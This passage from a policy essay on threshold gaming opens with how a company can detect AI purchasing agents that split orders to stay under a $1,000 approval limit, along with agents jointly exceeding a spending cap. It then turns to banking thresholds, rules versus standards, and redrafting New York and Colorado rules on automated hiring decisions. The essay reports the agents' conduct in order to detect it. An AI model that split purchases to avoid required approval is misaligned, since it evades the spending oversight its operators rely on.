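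A price of $999 should never be treated as suspicious on its own. Carril found spikes at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000 throughout the federal data, and most of them were far from any limit.

Genuinely separate orders are harder to rule out. For *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020), the Spanish non-profit Civio searched for contracts that together exceeded the legal limit. An investigator can decide whether such purchases belong together by checking whether they form a "functional unit", a set of things that serve their purpose only in combination. A laptop and the memory it needs to run are one unit, but a laptop and a box of toner are not.

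An agent may also stay under $1,000 because someone told it to keep to a budget, so the log should include the agent's instructions. Current models are good at keeping to budgets. In Chen and colleagues' study, 304 of the 324 runs that centred on a budget succeeded. A budget applies to the whole job, so related orders made within a $1,000 budget add up to less than $1,000, while the parts of a split order add up to more.

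Duplicate payments can also look like splitting. When simulated sellers demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. A reviewer can distinguish two $600 payments for one $600 item from a split $1,200 order by counting the deliveries.

### What the search can miss

Several agents can together exceed a limit that none of them exceeds alone, like the customer-service agents that jointly broke a $40 cap. The company therefore has to group orders across all its agents. FinCEN, the US agency that receives the banks' cash reports, considered a similar case involving human agents. A customer had given cash to two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN's ruling starts from the principle that an institution must report if it knows that a customer's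 transactions total more than $10,000 in a day.

A daily total misses orders spread over weeks, but a longer window flags more innocent orders. A team that spends $150 a week on stationery, for example, passes $1,000 in the seventh week. Monthly totals are therefore more useful for a project with a clear end, such as fitting out an office, than for routine supplies.

If an agent keeps its orders small out of a habit learned in training, step one may find no excess, and step two may flag about the same number of groups under each limit. Someone should still read a sample of the flagged groups before concluding that the agent isn't splitting orders.

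### When a person should investigate

Being close to a limit shouldn't be enough to start an investigation. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that banks needn't file a suspicious activity report solely because transactions are at or near $10,000. They must file only if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that something unlawful is going on. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury official called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

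No standard says when a company should investigate an agent, but these responses would be a reasonable start:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One order just below the limit | None |
| Related orders that serve one need and together reach the limit | A person reviews the whole purchase as if the agent had asked for approval |
| A description that hides the link between orders or misstates what the agent bought | Investigate the agent, and require approval for all its orders in the meantime |
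| More flagged groups under the lower limit, with a 95 per cent range that excludes zero | Investigate the set-up, including the agent's instructions, its training rewards and who last changed them |

The made-up company has only 42 flagged groups per 1,000 requests, so a person could read them all. A company that runs several detectors should set one target for the total number of alerts. When Srivastava and Paul tuned seven detectors to flag 10 per cent of sessions each, the detectors together sent 47 per cent of sessions to review.

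Reviewing every flagged payment costs too much when the payments are tiny. The median payment in the data behind Srivastava and Paul's simulation was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. They recommend that a person instead examine the agent once enough evidence about it has built up. They estimate that reviewing single payments becomes worth the cost at a median payment of about five cents, far below the size of a purchase that would need a manager's approval.

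## Writing rules that are harder to avoid

A company that finds its agents splitting orders can change the limit the same afternoon. A legislature may need years to amend a law, so it has more reason to think about avoidance before it writes the trigger. The main design choices each make a different kind of gaming harder, and all of them have a cost:

| Design choice | Gaming it makes harder | Main cost |
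|---|---|---|
| A vague standard instead of a bright line | Stopping just short of a known line | Legal fees, excess caution |
| Several small steps instead of one cliff | Moving a long way to escape one large cost | More lines to watch |
| A presumption that the tool is covered | Adding a token reviewer | Paperwork for honest deployers |
| Counting related systems together | Splitting | Disputes about what is related |
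| An anti-avoidance clause | Arrangements that nobody foresaw | Uncertainty about lawful redesigns |
| A register of claimed exemptions | Quietly deciding that the rule doesn't apply | Filing, and some loss of secrecy |
| Random audits and protection for staff | Changes that exist only on paper | Inspectors' time |

### Bright lines and standards

A limit of 10,000 people screened is a bright line, while "substantially assist" is what lawyers call a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a bright line means before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard means afterwards. A bright line therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, so it suits questions that many people face often.

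Suppose 5,000 employers each pay a lawyer $2,000 to interpret "substantially assist", for a total of $10 million. If the city could write an equally accurate definition for $1 million, the net saving would be $9 million. With only ten employers, the advice would cost $20,000, far less than the definition.

Deployers can stop just short of a precise line, but a vague one can lead them to limit their tools more than the law requires. Suppose a tool's influence on decisions is 40 on a scale of 100, and the deployer's lawyer thinks a court is equally likely to draw the line anywhere between 20 and 60. Cutting the influence to 30 lowers the chance of being over the line from 50 to 25 per cent. If being over it would cost the deployer $200,000, the cut lowers its expected cost by $50,000. But if the court later draws the line at 50, the deployer has limited a useful tool unnecessarily. Craswell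 and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty can lead to too much compliance or too little, depending partly on how likely punishment is.

Lawmakers can also add examples of what a standard covers or excludes. In July, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) asked Colorado to list decisions that the law covers, such as ranking staff for layoffs or placing students in advanced courses, and to say that the list is incomplete. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the state to name tools that generally fall outside the law, including eligibility checks that apply criteria people set in advance.

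Both lists would save legal fees, but deployers could also design systems to fit a list of exclusions. A deployer could have a model score each applicant, use a simple program to reject everyone who scores below 40, and present that program as an eligibility check. This is the "reverse AI-washing" described earlier. The Chamber's exclusion would be safer if it applied only where no model had produced the numbers being checked.

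### Cliffs and steps

Suppose a deployer must spend $100,000 a year once its tool screens 10,000 people, and loses $20 for each person it doesn't screen. A deployer that would otherwise screen 14,000 people would lose about $80,000 by stopping at 9,999, so it would save about $20,000 overall. Stopping at 9,999 saves money for any deployer that would otherwise screen between 10,000 and about 15,000 people.

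Now suppose the duties come in four steps of $25,000, at 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 people. If there are ten deployers in every band of 1,000, the two designs compare as follows:

| | One jump of $100,000 | Four jumps of $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Places to bunch | 1 | 4 |
| Range above each line where stopping pays | 5,000 people | 1,250 people |
| Deployers that move | 50 | 50 |
| Average cut in screening | 2,500 people | 625 people |

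With four steps instead of a single cliff, just as many deployers move, but each moves a quarter as far. Even more could move if the last few people a deployer screens are worth less to it than the rest. The gaming is also harder to detect, because 12 or 13 extra deployers at each of four thresholds stand out less than 50 at one.

Steps work better when avoidance has a fixed cost. In the earlier cost model, restructuring cost $30,000, not counting any risk of rejection, and nobody would pay that to avoid a $25,000 step. This holds only if each restructuring avoids a single step. A deployer that screens 50,000 people and rewrites its weights to fall outside "substantially assist" avoids all four steps at once and still saves $100,000.

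If a rule's burden rises gradually, there is no jump to avoid. Until December 2014, a British home buyer paid £2,500 in tax on a price of £250,000 and £7,500 if the price was a pound higher. Best and Kleven (2018) found in *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes* that sales bunched just below prices where the tax jumped. In December 2014, the government began applying each rate only to the part of the price within its band, so the extra pound added five pence to the tax. Some duties on automated decisions can't work this way, since an employer either sends notices or doesn't, but the size of an audit could grow with the number of applicants.

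### A critique of fixed thresholds in banking

*Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026), a paper for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), sets out the case against fixed cutoffs. Zywicki is a law professor, and the views are his own. The centre takes money from companies, including some that favour the ideas in its publications and some that oppose them.

American banks face extra consumer-protection supervision and a cap on debit-card fees once their assets pass $10 billion. Zywicki argues that banks near such thresholds slow their growth, break up their operations or merge to spread the cost, and that lawmakers often failed to explain why they chose a particular figure. Size is also an imperfect measure of risk, as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank showed. Fixed amounts go out of date. In 1970, Congress set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000, which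 would be more than $80,000 today.

The costs he cites are small compared with these claims. Alvero, Ando and Xiao estimate that a bank loses about 0.41 per cent of annual profits by crossing $10 billion, and 0.11 per cent, or about $4.16 million a year, by crossing $50 billion. However, their estimate leaves out the card fees that banks lose at $10 billion, which may matter more.

Zywicki accepts some thresholds but wants lawmakers to index them to inflation, review them regularly and supervise banks more according to risk. Indexing is easy to support, and California already adjusts its revenue threshold. Supervision by risk replaces the threshold with a regulator's judgement, which brings back the drawbacks of a standard. But his point about size applies to California's revenue threshold, which doesn't account for how much harm a company's software could do.

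### Giving a gameable measure less weight

Regulators often have to rely on figures that deployers can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) proves that a decision-maker can do better by committing to give such figures less weight than they seem to deserve.

In a made-up version, a regulator rates how much each deployer's tool influences decisions, and inspects those with high ratings for longer. It has only the deployers' own reports. Each report equals the tool's true influence plus a distortion, which depends on the deployer's skill at gaming and grows with the weight, b, that the regulator gives the reports. If true influence and gaming skill each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the average squared error in the ratings is:

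error = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term comes from paying too little attention to real differences between deployers, and the second from gaming.

| Weight on the reports | Error from ignoring real differences | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving the reports full weight is as bad as ignoring them. A regulator that kept refitting its formula to the latest reports would settle at a weight of 0.68, the best weight for the reports that deployers send at that point, but 0.59 gives a smaller error. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the formula uses the existing reports, but it makes gaming less worthwhile, so the next reports are more accurate.

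The regulator must keep the lower weight even when the improved reports seem to justify more. The gain also depends on deployers differing in skill, because if they all distorted their reports equally, the regulator could subtract the same amount from each. The result concerns ratings that vary smoothly, so it is only a guide when the trigger is yes-or-no. Still, it suggests that the weights in an employer's policy should be one piece of evidence about a tool's influence, whereas one of New York's tests depends entirely on them.

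### Who has to prove what

A presumption shifts the burden of proof to the deployer and also affects which records the deployer creates. The law firm Seyfarth noted that either of Colorado's proposed standards could require organisations to keep evidence of independent human judgement.

Standard 1 would have encouraged recruiters to record a view before seeing the score, which would have changed how they work. Standard 2, which the state chose, encourages them to read other information, but it also encourages them to write notes that merely suggest they did. For example, a vendor could add a button that writes "reviewed CV and work history" in every file.

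Some business groups want to rely more on the reviewer's formal role. Crenshaw proposed that the authority to approve, modify or reject a recommendation should count as an objective sign of meaningful involvement. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked for a "human-involvement standard" and for a statement that automatically selecting cases for human review doesn't materially influence a decision. But firms can easily grant authority on paper, and selecting cases can greatly affect outcomes. If software approves most applicants and sends the rest to a sceptical reviewer, its selection partly determines who gets refused.

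The Chamber also objected to keeping detailed records of the reviews that people can request after an adverse outcome, because those records could be used against a business in court. The concern is fair because a deployer that tests its reviewers and finds a problem has created evidence against itself. American lending law offers a partial solution. Lenders that test themselves for discrimination can generally keep the results out of a lawsuit if they act to correct any likely violation. A similar privilege would make deployers less afraid to test reviewers by hiding a tool's output from some of them and comparing their decisions with those of the others.

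### Consumer and business groups in Colorado

In joint comments filed in July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay supported the statute's definition of "materially influence" but wanted Colorado to interpret "consequential decision" broadly. They said a decision should not be exempt just because a person gives it a final "rubber stamp", and that a score from ChatGPT should count like any other score if someone uses it in deciding. They also wanted the affected person's view, not the deployer's, to determine whether an outcome is adverse. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) had similarly argued that a broad definition would make the earlier Colorado act harder to evade.

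Business groups said the rules would cover too much and start too soon. Crenshaw warned that small businesses might give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market, while large ones could absorb the cost. In October, Crenshaw asked for a published estimate of compliance costs and at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology, banking and other groups raised concerns about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws on the day of the hearing.

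EPIC had anticipated the argument about cost, replying that the law exists to protect consumers, not to make these tools easier for businesses to use, and that lawmakers had already weakened it considerably to reduce the burden. This is a good answer to a general complaint about cost, but it doesn't show that each duty is worth its cost. The Chamber also gives no figure to support its warning about small businesses. The Colorado Attorney General explains that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the draft's publication in the state register, so the deadline had passed long before October.

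Lawmakers could reduce some costs without narrowing the trigger. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) recommended aligning the law's definitions, notices and consumer rights with those in Colorado's privacy act. A company would then run one set of procedures instead of two.

The Chamber's proposed safe harbour is riskier. It would protect businesses that comply with comparable rules elsewhere, such as California's. But a business whose reviewers pass California's test of human involvement has no duties under those rules, so it could claim to comply without doing anything. The safe harbour should cover only businesses that carry out the other state's duties.

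A delay would help honest businesses prepare, but it would also give others time to restructure to avoid the rules. Colorado could have addressed both concerns by starting the record-keeping duty before the others. Investigators would then have had records of each tool from before its deployer had a reason to change it.

### Related systems and unforeseen arrangements

Counting related actions together is the most direct remedy for splitting. In the earlier agent example, counting the day's total removed the gain from dividing a purchase. The EU's merger regulation applies the same idea over two years. Two or more deals between the same parties in that period can count as one, so a buyer can't stay below the thresholds by acquiring a company in pieces.

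For automated decisions, the simplest rule would add up the weight of all automated output about the same person in the same decision. An employer that replaced one score worth 60 per cent with three worth 20 per cent each would still be at 60 per cent. The deployer would have to collect information from several vendors, and there would be disputes over what to count together, such as a background check and a personality test.

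No list of related systems can cover every arrangement, so some laws add a general anti-avoidance clause. Under US merger rules, the authorities must disregard any device companies use to avoid notifying them of a deal, and look at the deal's substance. In 2016 Canon bought Toshiba's medical-equipment business. According to the government's complaint, Canon paid $6.1 billion for options on the shares, while a company created for the deal paid about $900 for the shares themselves and held them until the authorities had cleared the purchase. The clause worked, in that Canon and Toshiba agreed in 2019 to pay $2.5 million each to settle the case, but the total was less than 0.1 per cent of the purchase price.

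A clause that depends on purpose requires evidence of purpose, such as a memo, which a careful deployer won't write. A clause about automated decisions could depend on effect instead, by disregarding any change that takes a tool outside the rule without reducing its influence. Changes that do reduce the tool's influence would then be safe whatever the motive. For the EU's AI Act, Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to state that a system remains in scope when a developer adds a human or rule-based "veneer". They also want independent assessors, rather than the companies themselves, to assess risk, though the Act's preamble notes that certifiers have limited experience so far. Yew and colleagues accept that some loopholes may be unavoidable in written law and that a few even lead to useful innovation.

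### Filings, audits and staff reports

A register makes a deployer or developer claim an exemption in writing. The EU's AI Act included this duty, which the Commission has since proposed dropping. Evidence from merger control suggests filing matters even when the law stays the same. In 2001 the US exempted many smaller mergers from advance notification, although the authorities could still challenge them. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero and that mergers between competitors rose sharply.

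Vendors could do some of the filing. Since 2004, UK law has required promoters of certain tax-avoidance schemes to disclose them, and clients to put the scheme's reference number on their tax returns. If a software vendor with 200 customers redesigned its product to fall outside a hiring law, the regulator could learn about all 200 from one filing.

A register is more useful if someone checks it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax authority, which audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers and banks also reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. People who had been audited reported more income the next year. The hiring equivalent would combine random audits with records from vendors.

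Random audits alone may not deter much gaming. If 1,000 employers claim an exemption and the city audits 50, each has a 5 per cent chance of being audited. If those caught lose $200,000, the audits add at most $10,000 to the expected cost of gaming, which saves $100,000 in the earlier model. But the audits would show roughly how common gaming is. If 10 of the 50 claims were false, the rate among all 1,000 would probably be between 9 and 31 per cent, a better estimate than anyone has now.

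Staff can see things that don't appear in any filing, such as a manager telling recruiters not to overrule the score. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had brought 17 per cent of them to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their responsibilities significantly changed. Legal protection for employees who report gaming puts little burden on deployers unless they retaliate, though a regulator must spend time sorting mistaken complaints from good ones.

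### Redrafting a "substantial assistance" clause

New York's rule is a good candidate for redrafting, because an employer can escape one of its tests by changing a number in its own policy. This version combines several of the choices above:

1. Automated tools substantially assist a hiring decision if their output has more than a minor effect on who is selected, whatever weight the employer's policy gives it.
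2. All automated output about the same candidate counts together, whoever supplies it.
3. The city presumes that output meets paragraph 1 if it scores, ranks, recommends or screens out candidates. The employer may rebut this by showing either:
   - that, among the half of candidates whom the tools rate lowest, using the output raises the rejection rate by less than 10 points, with the whole 95 per cent range below 10; or
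   - that reviewers recorded a yes-or-no decision on every candidate before seeing any output, and later changed fewer than 1 in 20.
4. The city disregards any change that would take a tool outside this section without materially reducing its effect on who is selected.
5. An employer that relies on paragraph 3 files a one-page statement of its evidence. The city publishes the statements and audits a random sample.
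6. No employer may punish a worker for reporting a breach or for overruling a tool.

The results differ from those under the present wording:

| Arrangement | Present wording | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, but recruiters copy the score | Outside on paper | Covered |
| Three scores at 20 per cent each and a recruiter's rating at 40 | Outside on a literal reading | Covered, unless a test shows little influence |
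| Recruiters decide first and rarely change their minds | Depends on the written weights | Outside |
| A score with the largest weight that hardly varies between applicants | Covered | Outside, if rerunning the formula without it confirms the small effect |

The 10-point limit is also a threshold, and employers will aim for 9. But an employer can honestly reach 9 only by reducing the tool's influence, which is the purpose of the rule. Employers could also fake the test, which is why there are random audits. Both 10 points and 1 in 20 are judgement calls, and no research supports those exact figures.

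If reviewers reject about 70 per cent of the lower-rated half anyway, an employer whose tool doesn't influence them would need about 330 applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the first test. At the earlier rate of ten minutes a file and $50 an hour, a second reader could check 330 files for about $2,750. An employer with 40 applicants can't run a useful test, so it would have to use the second route or commission the audit.

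Business groups would probably object that employers with independent reviewers must still prove that the reviewers are independent. Consumer groups could object to the 10-point threshold. With 1,000 applicants, a 9-point influence on the lower-rated half means that about 45 people are turned down because of a tool that nobody has to audit.

The redraft also leaves open the gap for software that picks people from a résumé database before they apply. Closing it would require a new definition of "candidate".
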